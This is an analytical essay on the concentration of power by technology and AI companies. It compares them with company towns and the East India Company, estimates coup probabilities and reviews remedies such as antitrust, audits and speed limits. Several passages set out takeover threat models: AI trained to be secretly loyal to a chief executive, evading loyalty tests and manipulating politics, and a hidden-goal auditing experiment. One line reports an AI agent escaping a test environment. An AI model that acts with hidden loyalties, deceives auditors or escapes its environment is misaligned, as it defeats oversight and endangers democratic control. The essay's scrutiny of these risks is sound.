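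After a financial panic in 1893, the company cut wages by about a quarter but did not cut rents. A hypothetical worker who earned $40 a month and paid $12 in rent would have seen the money he had left after rent fall from $28 to $18, or by 36 per cent. If his employer and landlord had been separate, he might have bargained with one of them or moved somewhere cheaper without worrying about his job.

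Pullman's workers went on strike in May 1894, and railway workers across much of the country refused to handle trains with Pullman cars. The company had no army of its own, but the government sided with it, and President Grover Cleveland sent in federal troops. About 30 people died, and the strike failed.

The Illinois attorney general sued the Pullman company, and in October 1898 the state's Supreme Court ruled four to three, in *People ex rel. Moloney v. Pullman's Palace-Car Co.*, that the company had no right to own its town. Its charter allowed it to make railway cars and to hold the land it needed for that. Pullman argued that skilled workers would not have come to an empty plain without homes, but the judges thought other builders and shopkeepers would soon have arrived because the site was so close to Chicago. They also called a town owned by a single company "incompatible with the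 theory and spirit of our institutions". The company took most of the next decade to sell the houses.

This ruling would be of little use against a company town today, because American companies no longer need a charter that lists what they may do. It was limited even at the time, because the judges accepted that a remote mine or sawmill might have to house its workers. In 1922–23 about half of the country's soft-coal miners still lived in company houses, including almost 80 per cent of those in West Virginia.

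Those figures come from a footnote in *Marsh v. Alabama* (1946), in which the U.S. Supreme Court took a different approach. The Gulf Shipbuilding Corporation owned Chickasaw, a suburb of Mobile, and paid a deputy sheriff to police it. Grace Marsh, a Jehovah's Witness, stood on a pavement near the post office and offered people religious literature. The company required a permit for this and would not give her one. When she refused to leave, the deputy arrested her, and the state convicted her of trespass.

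The U.S. Supreme Court rejected Alabama's argument that a company could control people in its town much as a homeowner controls guests. Chickasaw looked and worked like any other town, anyone could walk in, and its residents needed uncensored information as much as other citizens did. Alabama therefore could not punish Marsh for breaking a company rule that a public town would have had no power to make. Justice Stanley Reed objected in dissent that the decision let people stay on private land against the owner's wishes and state law.

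*Marsh* let the company keep Chickasaw but required it to respect freedom of speech and religion there. The ruling gave residents no say in who managed the town. Courts have refused to extend it to ordinary shopping centres, and in 2020 a federal appeals court refused to extend it to YouTube, although far more people use YouTube than ever visited Chickasaw. Starbase is a legally incorporated city, so it must respect constitutional rights regardless of *Marsh*.

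### How a modern technology company differs

Marcuzzi and Terzi see the East India Company's circumstances returning in outer space, with a dominant company, vague law, rival great powers and a government that needs the company too much to restrain it. The comparison helps explain why a government might hesitate to restrain a company, but it is less useful for predicting what the company would do next, because today's companies lack much of what the East India Company had.

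The most obvious difference between the East India Company and today's technology companies is that the East India Company commanded its own soldiers. It could start a war before London heard about it. SpaceX and the AI companies supply armies that take orders from states. They can make an army less effective by withdrawing a service, as Ukraine found, but they cannot occupy a province.

They also have no province to tax. The Company's move from trade to government depended on revenue from millions of farmers who could not take their land elsewhere. Marcuzzi and Terzi acknowledge that space has no native population to conquer, but they argue that companies can accumulate power there in the same way. That seems right about market power and dependence but more doubtful about government, because a company on the Moon would have to pay for its own soldiers and officials without any taxpayers.

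A supplier of satellites or AI may have more in common with a banker like Jacob Fugger, who influenced a war without governing anyone. In 1508 the Holy Roman Emperor Maximilian I, who owed Fugger money, attacked Venice, Fugger's largest trading client. According to *Merchants of Power* (Reed and Sage-Passant, 2026), Fugger gave the campaign only token support. After Maximilian lost, Fugger advanced him 20,000 florins on condition that he make peace and use no other banker. *Merchants of Power* also describes how the Hanseatic League, an alliance of trading towns, used blockades and credit to bully kings, until those kings built up their own industries and trade routes. Europe's plans for its own satellites and cloud services follow the same logic, though a modern government may not have generations to carry them out.

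Events now move much faster than they did for the East India Company, which took 157 years to get from its charter to Plassey. SpaceX's share of all the mass launched into orbit rose from below 10 per cent in 2014 to nearly 80 per cent in 2025, though much of that was its own Starlink satellites, so the figure exaggerates how far others rely on its rockets. A reform that took 93 years would come far too late for a company that grew this fast. But a president can telephone a chief executive and get an answer the same day, while George III's ministers had to wait most of a year. Fast communication helps a company's home government far more than it helps a foreign customer.

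The East India Company also needed many people to do its work. On the eve of the 1857 rebellion it had roughly 300,000 Indian soldiers and about 50,000 British ones. It could rule only while most of the Indian soldiers obeyed, and when much of its Bengal army mutinied, it lost India within 18 months. Pullman's workers had a weaker version of the same power, because the railways couldn't run trains without them. Technology companies employ far fewer people for the power they have, and if AI removed the need for human cooperation, a company that governed badly might never face a mutiny or a strike.

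## Whether the outcome would be catastrophic or permanent

The famine in Bengal under the East India Company killed at least a million people, so the Company's rule was catastrophic, but it wasn't permanent. Rule by a company could also be permanent without killing anyone. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) defines permanent disempowerment as the loss of all meaningful influence over civilisation's long-term course, along with every realistic way of regaining it, and notes that people might remain alive and even prosperous. It also warns that evidence for one step towards disaster is not evidence for the whole path. People who worry about technology companies often skip steps because they have very different outcomes in mind.

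### Three outcomes and the steps between them

In the mildest outcome, public services get worse and officials become less answerable for them. This has already happened in part. It requires only that a government depend on a supplier it cannot easily inspect or replace, and it could happen even if AI never improved. In December 2025 Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought and co-author of *AI-enabled coups*, told the interviewer Zershaaneh Qureshi that if AI stayed at its current level forever, she would worry only about a moderate concentration of power, within the range seen in the past.

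A worse outcome is a country run for a company's benefit. Stead and Hobbs define power as the ability to get the outcomes one favours even when others resist. By that definition, the company would have to get its way when ministers, voters or judges opposed it, and keep getting it after elections. In Hadshar's description of how this might look in the United States, elections continue, but parties choose their candidates with the help of biased AI from big technology companies. Nobody has a job, so people vote for whoever offers the best state handouts. A few oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment. Voters might not object, because they would be getting richer.

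Permanent control of the world by a few people would require much more than control of one country. No country produces more than a quarter of world GDP, according to 80,000 Hours, so even a company that ran the United States would face rivals with most of the world's income, several of them with nuclear weapons. It would have to defeat or absorb them, and then stop new rivals from appearing. Hadshar suggests that a few powers could instead divide the world between them and have AI enforce the deal forever, though she isn't sure this will be technically possible.

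Suppose, with invented figures, that there is a 10 per cent chance that a company will come to run a country for its own benefit, a 10 per cent chance that it would then gain control of the world, and a 50 per cent chance that this control would be permanent. The chance of all three, which is the worst outcome, is 0.5 per cent. Someone might raise the second figure to 50 per cent if they think that AI capable of capturing one country would also be very useful against others. The chance of the worst outcome would then be 2.5 per cent. Most of the disagreement about that outcome concerns the second and third steps, for which there is the least evidence.

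### Objections to a corporate takeover

A frontier AI company's enormous data centres are easy to find and cannot be moved quickly. A government that saw a coup coming could cut off their electricity and have the company's staff arrested. Corporate takeover scenarios therefore depend on the government not noticing the coup or not wanting to stop it.

They also depend on what soldiers and police officers believe about one another. In episode 46 of *AXRP* (2025), a podcast about AI risk, Tom Davidson draws on *Seizing Power*, a book by the political scientist Naunihal Singh. Singh argues that soldiers want to avoid a bloodbath and end up on the winning side, so a coup succeeds when the plotters convince everyone that everyone else has already accepted it. This is why plotters capture radio stations. Davidson thinks a tenth of an army could win even if the rest opposed the coup, as long as those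 opponents didn't know how many others agreed with them. Similarly, secretly loyal AI might need to run only 10 per cent of the military's systems if the other 90 per cent did nothing in a constitutional crisis.

A government may also prefer to cooperate with the company. *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?* (Sinha, 2026) reports President Trump telling the UN General Assembly in September 2026 that whoever wins AI "wins". The American government depends on companies to compete in AI. It spent roughly $3.3 billion on AI research outside defence in the 2025 fiscal year, while private investment in American AI exceeded $109 billion in 2024, according to *The AI Balance of Power*, from the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR). This dependence is a good reason to expect lenient regulation and generous contracts, but not to expect a president to tolerate a coup, since he would be the first to lose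 his job. A cooperative government therefore makes it easier for a company to run a country for its own benefit than to seize it openly.

Another objection is that no company is far enough ahead of its competitors. In late 2026 the leading AI companies are close in capability, and open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trail them by months. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect highly capable models to remain widely available (*The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, 2026). If other people have AI that is nearly as capable, they can use it to look for hidden loyalties, defend their computers and compete for customers.

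A lag of a few months would matter more if AI sped up AI research. If research ran ten times as fast as today, a rival six months behind would lack what now takes five years to discover. Kapoor and colleagues doubt that AI can yet do such research on its own. In their first tests, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers that AI agents had written. But they also describe rapid progress on tasks whose answers are easy to check, and much AI research is of this kind, such as making a program run faster. A company's lead could therefore grow before its AI could write a good paper. Governments might also end the competition by merging rival projects for national security. And a downloaded model is of limited use against a company with a thousand times as many chips to run its own.

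AI companies also depend on investors and chip makers, who could refuse to provide more money or chips. But they would need to know what the company was planning, and they might want a share of the gains. Hadshar thinks enormous returns on capital could make many powerful people better off and so less inclined to resist. The company could also keep using the chips it already owned. Still, it would find this dependence hard to escape, because replacing an army or outgrowing the world economy would require far more chips than it had, and new chip factories take years to build.

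Kapoor and colleagues give a more general reason for doubt, arguing that the slow pace at which people and organisations change limits AI's effects on society more than the technology does. An army does not hand its weapons to a new supplier in a month, and a tax office may need years to replace a database. Slow adoption would seriously hinder any plot that needed ministries and armed forces to install the company's AI first, but it would be less of a problem for a company that used AI mainly inside its own offices. The same institutions would also be slow to respond to a plot. Hadshar points out that today's checks and balances evolved over centuries to work at human speed. Kapoor and colleagues agree that institutions need serious reform, but also regard them as an important source of stability.

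Finally, almost everyone would lose from an extreme concentration of power, including the staff of rival companies and many people who are powerful now, so they ought to join together to prevent it. Hadshar accepts that this is the best objection to her view, but replies that events might move too fast, that a war or mass unemployment might distract people, and that the beginning of a permanent change might look much like ordinary corruption. These are reasons resistance could fail, but they do not show that it would, and people have often organised against much smaller losses.

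### What makes an arrangement reversible

To undo such an arrangement, someone would need enough force to challenge the people in charge, and enough others would need to know what was going on. Courts would have to be able to respond to complaints with orders that someone would carry out. The country would also have to manage without the company while it found a replacement.

Rival powers brought down some of the worst regimes of the last century. Foreign armies conquered Nazi Germany, and the Soviet Union lost a long and visible competition with countries that had different political and economic systems. As Hadshar says, a single world power would have no such rivals. AI could help one country or company pull so far ahead that nobody could challenge it. But if capable AI stays cheap and widely available, it could help smaller states too, as interceptor drones have helped Ukraine against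 a much larger air force.

Rulers can also lose power because ordinary people stop cooperating. Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that became so unpopular throughout society that it handed power back to a more democratic government. The soldiers could not run the country by themselves, but with powerful enough AI they might have been able to.

Singh's theory suggests that what people know about one another matters, not only what they know about the government. A regime that most soldiers hate can survive if each of them thinks the others support it. Hadshar worries that the world will change too fast for anyone to follow without AI to filter the news, and that the filters could favour whoever built them. She is particularly concerned about journalists and judges, who may do more to limit power than the public as a whole. AI could also check politicians' claims or help millions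 of people discover that they agree and act together, but it could help a group of plotters coordinate too.

AI could help courts by reading a company's records in days instead of months. But the company could use similar AI to produce more records, motions and appeals than any judge could handle, so the advantage would depend on who had the better system. AI could not help with enforcement in the same way, because a judge needs officers to carry out an order. If machines controlled by the company had replaced those officers, the court could do little to enforce a ruling against it.

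AI could also make suppliers either harder or easier to replace. An office that lets AI do its work tends to lose the people who knew how to do it, which makes leaving a supplier harder. But AI is also good at rewriting software, which is much of the work of changing supplier. If AI halved the time needed to replace a supplier, it would roughly halve the harm that a supplier's withdrawal could do. A government could also keep its own copy of an open-weight model, which no company could withdraw.

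*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) makes the much gloomier claim that today's concentration of power through AI infrastructure "will be nearly impossible to reverse once established". That is too strong for the present situation. Breaking up a cloud company or building a rival one would be slow and extremely expensive, but governments have done comparable things before, and they still have the armies, courts and tax revenue to do them again. The claim would be more plausible if AI did much of the work of soldiers and officials and only one company could supply that AI.

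### What the experts think

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, tried to quantify these worries. They recruited 272 AI experts from 37 countries for a Delphi study, in which people answer anonymously, read one another's ratings and reasons, and can then revise their answers. Between September and November 2025, 214 of the experts completed all three rounds. The study covered 24 risks, but experts estimated the severity only of those they knew about, and 80 claimed expertise in "power centralization". For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the next five years.

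The experts who rated power centralisation gave it, on average, an 18 per cent chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030 if governments and companies carried on as before, and an 11 per cent chance if they took pragmatic, cost-effective measures. The risk was among the five most severe on the list. Of all the experts, 23.5 per cent named it as one of the three risks that worried them most, a share second only to that for weapons and cyberattacks.

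The 18 per cent figure has a 95 per cent confidence interval of 12.1 to 24.8 per cent, which describes the uncertainty in the panel's average, not the range of its members' opinions. Saeri and colleagues say experts disagreed sharply about how likely catastrophe was, especially for risks like this one that have no historical record.

The figure covers more than the chance that a few people will permanently control the world. Harm counted as catastrophic if it included more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or "global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in". An authoritarian takeover without lock-in counted as "severe", one level lower. The description of the risk covered the unfair sharing of AI's benefits as well as the concentration of power. One expert explained a severe rating by imagining financial harm rather than tyranny, with large companies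 driving AI start-ups out of business and wiping out their investors.

The experts may also have been unusually worried. Many specialise in AI risk, and Saeri and colleagues note that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than forecasters with good track records do. Forecasting tournaments have put the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at 0.01 to 0.35 per cent, but one tournament set the threshold at 800 million deaths, so the figures are not directly comparable.

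The study is good evidence that many people who work on AI risk take power concentration seriously and doubt that modest measures would be enough. In *Governing rapid technological change* (2025), 55 per cent of a European panel were also especially worried about concentration of power as a risk to democracy, more than chose disinformation. But agreement among experts cannot show that their probabilities are accurate, because there are no past cases of AI-driven lock-in to check them against.

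### Companies or governments

Saeri and colleagues did not ask whether companies or governments would end up with the power. CFR came closer to asking this in a survey of 350 experts. It reports that almost 70 per cent expected frontier AI companies to be the most powerful non-state actors by 2035, and 75 per cent expected non-state actors to gain leverage over the state. However, a company only has to surpass other companies, charities and armed groups to be the most powerful non-state actor. The respondents also worried that companies would capture their regulators, which fits a country run for a company's benefit much better than a coup.

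In The Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence, w/ Tom Davidson*, Davidson puts the combined chance of an AI-enabled coup by a government or a company at about 10 per cent over 30 years. His account of recent history gives some reason to worry about heads of state. Established democracies have been good at preventing military coups but less good at stopping elected leaders from removing the checks on their own power, as happened in Venezuela. A head of state also starts with legal authority over the army. Davidson points out that current law might allow a president to have military robots programmed to obey the commander-in-chief. A company that wanted the robots to obey it would have to hide that instruction.

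In *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world*, team members at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimate that there is a 2 to 20 per cent chance that a chief executive will use AI to become dictator, assuming that AI systems do not take over themselves.

| Estimate | Event | Who would hold power | Period | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saeri and colleagues | catastrophic harm from power centralisation | not specified | 5 years | 18% |
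| Davidson | AI-enabled coup | a government or a company | 30 years | about 10% |
| AI Futures Project | chief executive becomes dictator | head of a company | not stated | 2–20% |

These numbers cannot all be estimates of the same danger. Spread evenly, 18 per cent over five years is about 4 per cent a year, while 10 per cent over 30 years is about a third of 1 per cent a year.

### Whether 20 per cent is reasonable

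The AI Futures Project illustrates its estimate with a story. The head of a company three to six months ahead of its rivals has AI systems that already do most of the research. He has an unmonitored model train the others to be secretly loyal to him, and each new generation inherits the loyalty. The government then merges the country's AI projects under a committee, which unknowingly gives his AI all their computing power. The AI flatters him on social media, quietly undermines his opponents and passes every test for hidden loyalties. Eventually he makes the important decisions, and the president's role is ceremonial.

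For this to happen, a company must have a commanding lead, its chief executive must decide to try, nobody must be able to catch the plot in time, and the AI must be good enough at politics to gain control of the country. If these four steps were equally likely, each would need a chance of about 67 per cent to give 20 per cent overall, and about 38 per cent to give 2 per cent. A tenfold disagreement about the total can therefore come from fairly modest disagreements about each step. The team also allows for other routes, such as a chief executive shaping the AI's written rules in his own favour, so each of the four steps could be somewhat less likely and still give the same totals.

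The lead is doubtful today because the top companies are so close to each other. The chief executive's ambition is harder to judge, but people in the industry have worried about it for years. OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever warned in an email against creating a structure that would let someone become a dictator. The email became public through Musk's lawsuit against Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive.

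The plot requires AI that reliably does what its trainer intends, but to stay secret it also requires tests too weak to reveal the goals the AI was trained to pursue. The project's researchers admit that these assumptions are in tension. If nobody can tell what goals the AI has, the chief executive can't confirm that it has the intended ones.

One reader doubted that subtle manipulation could multiply someone's odds of becoming ruler by more than about ten, which would turn a chance of one in a thousand into one in a hundred. The reader argued that TikTok already had great influence over what people watched but was probably never able to put a candidate of its choice in power. But the reader thought that AI vastly better than people at politics would probably succeed. This step therefore depends on AI reaching a level of political ability that nobody has yet observed.

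On present evidence, 20 per cent looks too high. It would require most of these steps to be more likely than not, or the other routes to add a lot to the total. Anyone who also saw a 30 per cent chance of AI taking over by itself would have to lower the 20 per cent to 14. A figure near 2 per cent is easier to defend, and even that is an alarming chance of dictatorship. None of these figures is an estimate of permanent rule, since a dictator who controlled one country would still have foreign rivals.

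The project's researchers also think that a government that was worried enough could stop a chief executive from making AI secretly loyal, and that doing so would be considerably easier than preventing AI from developing harmful goals of its own. Their estimate therefore depends partly on a guess about how much governments will do.

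## What governments could do, and what each remedy risks

*Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) pointed out that Congress had passed no new law eleven weeks after the heads of the leading AI companies called for outside oversight in September 2026. Governments are more familiar with older remedies, such as hiring a second supplier or suing a monopolist. Most remedies transfer power from a company to someone else, often a government, so whether they seem wise depends on which of the four views one holds.

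### Making suppliers easier to replace

The least controversial remedy is to have a second supplier ready. The Pentagon did this in 2026 when it brought other AI companies into its classified networks after its break with Anthropic. People who hold any of the four views can support this remedy, including advocates of private cities, who rely on competition to keep private rulers from abusing their power.

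A second supplier helps much only if it is unlikely to fail at the same time as the first. Suppose a European ministry faces a 1 per cent chance each year that its American cloud company will decide to cut it off, and a 4 per cent chance that the US government will order all American companies to do so (these figures are invented). Adding a second American supplier reduces the ministry's chance of losing all service from about 5 per cent to about 4. Adding a European supplier with its own, independent 1 per cent chance of cutting the ministry off reduces it to about 0.05 per cent, but the European service may cost more or do less.

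A government can also own the equipment, as the European Union plans to with its IRIS² satellites. Britain opened a public supercomputer in Bristol, Isambard-AI, in July 2025. With 5,448 AI processors, it is useful to researchers but could not train a frontier model. Musk's xAI had about 200,000 processors in Memphis that summer. Isambard-AI also runs on chips from Nvidia, an American company. People who think companies now rival states have the most reason to want public equipment, but a government that owns a network can spy on its users or switch it off.

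Contracts are cheaper. A customer can require notice before a supplier withdraws, and can ask for "step-in rights", which let the customer or another company run the service if the supplier stops. Microsoft's 2025 promise to let European partners take over its cloud services is an example, though nobody has tested it. Notice alone achieves little. In the earlier example of a government that would lose 10 units a month for 24 months, three months' notice reduces the loss from 240 units to 210. If the government also has a standby supplier that needs three months to take over, the same notice reduces the loss to zero.

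Step-in rights work best when the government can physically reach the equipment. Ukraine could not have sent engineers into SpaceX's control rooms, whatever its contract said. Contracts therefore suit people who think states remain in command, and they work better for powerful states than for weak ones.

### Antitrust and a duty to serve

The AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the industry, argues that a few large companies dominate AI because they control the computing power, data and staff it needs. It sees antitrust law as one way to reduce their power, and in 2025 it counted the US government's cases against Google and Meta as major wins.

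Both cases have since become less encouraging. In September 2025 a judge who had found that Google illegally monopolised search ordered it to share some data with competitors but refused to make it sell its Chrome browser. In November another judge ruled that the government had not shown that Meta was still a monopolist. Each case had taken nearly five years, and the market had changed by then. Antitrust appeals both to people who hold the technopolar view and to those who fear a corporate takeover, but AI can change a great deal during a case that long.

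Antitrust law also does little about a company that is dominant because its product is better. SpaceX launches most American military satellites largely because its rivals' rockets were late. A court could separate SpaceX's rocket business from Starlink so that competing satellite networks could buy launches on equal terms, but the Pentagon would still need the same rockets.

A duty to serve keeps a company intact but limits its right to turn customers away, as the law has long done with telephone companies. American regulators tried to apply a similar rule to internet providers, barring them from blocking or slowing lawful traffic. A federal appeals court struck down that rule in January 2025 because the regulators lacked the power to make it. A legislature could still grant that power, and people who think platforms already govern their users would have good reason to support it.

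A broad duty to serve, if applied to AI, would have forced Anthropic to drop its restrictions on surveillance and autonomous killing. It would remove a company's ability to refuse, one of the few checks left if the state and technology companies merge. A narrower duty could let a supplier refuse some uses when it signs a contract but forbid it to add restrictions later without notice. Anthropic would have met that standard, but whoever slowed Ukraine's drones in October would not have.

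### Founders' votes

A government could also change who controls a company from inside. Many technology companies have two classes of shares, and the founder's class often carries ten votes a share. If a founder owns a fraction s of all the shares, and everyone else has one vote a share,

founder's share of the votes = 10s ÷ (10s + 1 − s)

A founder whose shares carry ten votes each, when all others carry one, has a majority with just over 9 per cent of the shares. *Who Will Control AI?* (Renta 2025) puts Mark Zuckerberg's share of the votes at Meta above 60 per cent, and Elon Musk has a majority at SpaceX. Other shareholders can object but cannot dismiss either man. The usual proposal is a "sunset", under which the extra votes expire after a set period, often seven years.

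American states are moving in the opposite direction. Renta, who works for a campaign group, writes that Delaware loosened its rules on insiders' conflicts of interest in 2025 after Musk and Zuckerberg threatened to incorporate their companies elsewhere. Texas now lets companies bar all but very large shareholders from suing. States compete for incorporations much as towns compete for residents in Tiebout's model, but the people choosing the state are often those its rules are meant to restrain.

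People who worry that a chief executive might use AI to seize power should want sunsets on founders' voting control, which make that less likely. So should Yarvin, whose company-state depends on shareholders being able to fire the manager. But ordinary shareholders may care more about profit than about safety. A founder who cannot be fired can turn down a lucrative contract or delay a model against investors' wishes. Without that protection, a company is somewhat more likely to put profit first.

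### Letting outsiders see

None of these remedies would reveal a secret plot to seize power, so people who fear one tend to put more weight on outside testing and disclosure. Those who think states are still in control should agree, because a government cannot control what it doesn't know about.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a proposed framework that would require CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, to evaluate models before release. The centre could not block a release, and a company could go ahead if the centre missed its deadline. An understaffed centre would therefore barely slow companies down. The framework would rely on private assessors, but there are only about five frontier companies, so the government could do the work itself, perhaps faster and more independently.

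Tests before release also come too late if the danger is inside the company. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to regularly send the state summaries of how they assess catastrophic risk from models they use internally. Anthropic has gone further voluntarily. In October it agreed to let METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, assess its models and safety practices, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). In November METR reported that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. Governments need figures like this to judge how quickly one company might pull ahead, and without outside assessment only the company would have them.

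To find hidden loyalties in a model, auditors would need to go beyond ordinary tests and examine its training data, code and internal workings. They would also need to confirm that the army received the same model they had checked. No law requires this yet. In an experiment that Anthropic published in 2025, researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to find it. Three succeeded, and the fourth, which could only talk to the model, failed. This is encouraging evidence that greater access helps auditors, but the researchers had planted the goal for an exercise, and a plotter would try harder to hide one. An auditor controlled by a president could also learn how to plant a hidden goal.

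Employees may notice things that auditors miss, and SB 53 protects staff who report serious dangers. This safeguard is inexpensive, but it works only while people can still see how the company trains its models.

Information helps only if someone acts on it. American bank examiners had found serious problems at Silicon Valley Bank well before it collapsed in March 2023 but did not force the bank to fix them in time.

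### Taking control

Emergency powers let a government direct a company without buying it. In September 2025 the Dutch government issued an order under a 1952 law that let it block decisions at Nexperia, a Dutch chip maker with a Chinese owner, because it feared that the company's technology and production were leaving Europe. But much of Nexperia's work happened in China, where the Dutch government had no authority. China then stopped exports from those operations, carmakers ran short of chips, and the Dutch suspended the order in November.

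The United States would have fewer such problems with its own AI companies, whose staff and many of whose data centres are on American soil. It could nationalise one by buying out the owners and appointing new managers, but it would also need to persuade the engineers to stay. It has not yet done this. The nearest recent case is Intel, where the government agreed in August 2025 to take a stake of about 10 per cent without a seat on the board.

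People who think states remain in command will see these powers as proof that they are right. People who fear a corporate takeover are more divided, because nationalisation would remove the danger of a chief executive seizing the company's AI but would give that AI to a president who already commands the army. This would complete the merger of state and corporate power that worries Bremmer.

### One holder, a few or thousands

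An alternative to concentrating AI in a government is to spread it widely, so that no company or president could dominate. But more people could then use it for cyberattacks or biological weapons, and nobody could take back a model that thousands of people had downloaded.

An example with invented figures shows how the two dangers change with the number of organisations that hold the most capable AI. Suppose each organisation has a 0.1 per cent chance a year of letting somebody misuse its AI disastrously, and a 10 per cent chance of having leaders who would build a secret loyalty into it. Suppose also that the organisations act independently and supply equal shares of the army's AI.

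| Organisations | At least one allows a disaster in a year | Plotters control more than half the army's AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 10% |
| 5 | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| 10,000 | almost 100% | almost zero |

On these assumptions, a handful of holders is much better than one or 10,000. Going from one organisation to five removes most of the danger of a coup and adds little danger of misuse, but going from there to 10,000 reduces the danger of a coup very little further and makes disaster nearly certain.

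The second column leaves out defenders, who would also have the AI and could use it to repair software or detect attacks. The third assumes that plotters need more than half of the army's AI. Davidson thinks a tenth of an army could be enough if the rest did nothing. If one corrupted supplier out of five could carry out a coup, five suppliers would be worse than one, because the chance that at least one was plotting would be 41 per cent. Dividing AI among companies protects a country only if somebody would use the loyal systems to resist.

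Governments can't limit powerful AI to five companies for long. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* warns that Chinese companies are only months behind, so criminals and foreign intelligence services may soon have hacking abilities like those of Anthropic's Mythos. To hold back powerful AI permanently, a government would need much more control over computers and people than any democracy has now.

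### Branches of government or several companies

One way to limit a government's use of AI is to divide control of it within the government. The Institute for Law & AI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* proposes that Congress approve major government AI systems, since these could replace the soldiers and civil servants who now restrain a president. The process would loosely follow the confirmation of senior officials. Congress could object to a particular system, so it would not have to write a law that anticipates every danger.

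The proposal has no legal force yet, and it would probably fail when the president's party controlled Congress and didn't want to object. It would also have to define what counts as a new system. Unlike a confirmed official, a model may be retrained every few months, and an update that nobody voted on could give it a new loyalty.

In his June 2026 essay on AI policy, Amodei suggested limits on government AI that would not depend on Congress approving each system. According to Ojha's *Dario's Treebeard Problem*, these include limits on the domestic use of autonomous weapons and a right for citizens to use AI when they deal with the state. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) goes further and proposes treating some advanced AI systems as holders of power alongside people, states and companies, with checks and balances among all four. This could help with gradual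 disempowerment, where nobody is plotting to take power, but it would help less against a coup, because a secretly loyal AI system would be acting for its owner.

Dividing AI among companies addresses a different danger. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* argues that commercial competition helps prevent a concentration of power. Competition does limit what one chief executive can do, but it is weaker against a president, who can threaten every company at once. Judge Henderson feared the Pentagon would do this to whoever replaced Anthropic. Congress, the courts and the army would also gain little from checking one another if they all relied on the same company's AI. Competition between companies and checks within government therefore work better together. If Congress and the army used different suppliers, a hidden loyalty in one company's AI could not corrupt both the army's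 systems and the people meant to inspect them.

### What the companies propose

The companies have asked for some of these controls. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that six of them signed a voluntary accord with Trump on 29 September 2026, covering internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarises the terms as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves".

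Two months later, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators working inside the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing of the most capable models. Amodei rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might get ahead. In *AI*, Parekh (2026) compares the evaluators to bank examiners and thinks the most far-reaching idea received the least attention. That idea would let the government stop a company from training a model at all if the model's safeguards did not match its abilities, which comes close to requiring a licence to train.

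The speed limit would make a company wait before using a new model to help build the next one. Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days. Even if building a model took no time, a 90-day wait would allow only four such steps a year, and a 60-day wait six. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for itself, which would allow 26. That wait hardly matters at today's pace, but it would begin to matter if AI could build its successor in a week, which is when outsiders would most need time to react.

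Waiting periods could also stop a leading company from pulling further ahead, but only if everyone observed them. If only the leader waited, its rivals would catch up, which would reduce the concentration of power but might put a less careful company in front.

OpenAI published its own proposal on the same day. It wants AI companies to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities, and to raise a limit only after showing adequate safeguards. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the proposal would measure the limits by perplexity, which is how well a model predicts text. OpenAI has not said where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. It says that it paused training of its most capable models in September, after an AI agent escaped from a test environment,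 and that the pause significantly hurt its competitive position.

Amodei's plan would strengthen government, and fits the view that states can and should remain in control. OpenAI's plan would leave the main decisions with a few companies, much as one would expect from Bremmer's technopolar view. People worried about a seizure of power might accept either plan as better than an unrestrained race.

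Neither is close to becoming law. Parekh notes that Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027 and are preparing AI legislation, but Trump would have to sign it, and he rejected the companies' calls for regulation in September.

### Regulatory capture and collusion

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, accuses Amodei of "regulatory capture", meaning that a large company is seeking rules that it can afford and its smaller competitors cannot. Audits and risk assessments cost roughly the same however much a company sells. If they cost $10 million a year, they would take 0.02% of revenue at a company with sales of $50 billion, but half at a start-up with sales of $20 million. In October Sacks also objected to a draft bill that he said Anthropic had written. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*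 (2026) reports that the bill would treat any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations as a frontier model. As computing gets cheaper, a fixed threshold like this applies to more small companies.

Safety advocates reply, according to VandeHei and Allen, that small models can be dangerous too, especially if people can download them and remove their safeguards. This is true, but it is a reason to cover small companies and doesn't make the rules cheaper for them. A better reply is that lawmakers can write the threshold differently. SB 53 reserves its heaviest duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million, and Amodei now prefers thresholds based on what a model can do. A power to block training would also apply first to the companies with the most capable models, including Amodei's. Still, Sacks has reason to worry about who would write the tests, because the leading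 companies employ many of the people who know how to write them.

A lawsuit filed in California on 18 September makes nearly the opposite complaint. Four subscribers to AI services accuse Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI company, of illegally agreeing to slow down, which would make the subscriptions worth less. Their main evidence is that the companies' leaders publicly endorsed Amodei's September essay on the day it appeared. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the subscribers object to companies using "collective restraint" as a shortcut, but not to each company slowing down by itself.

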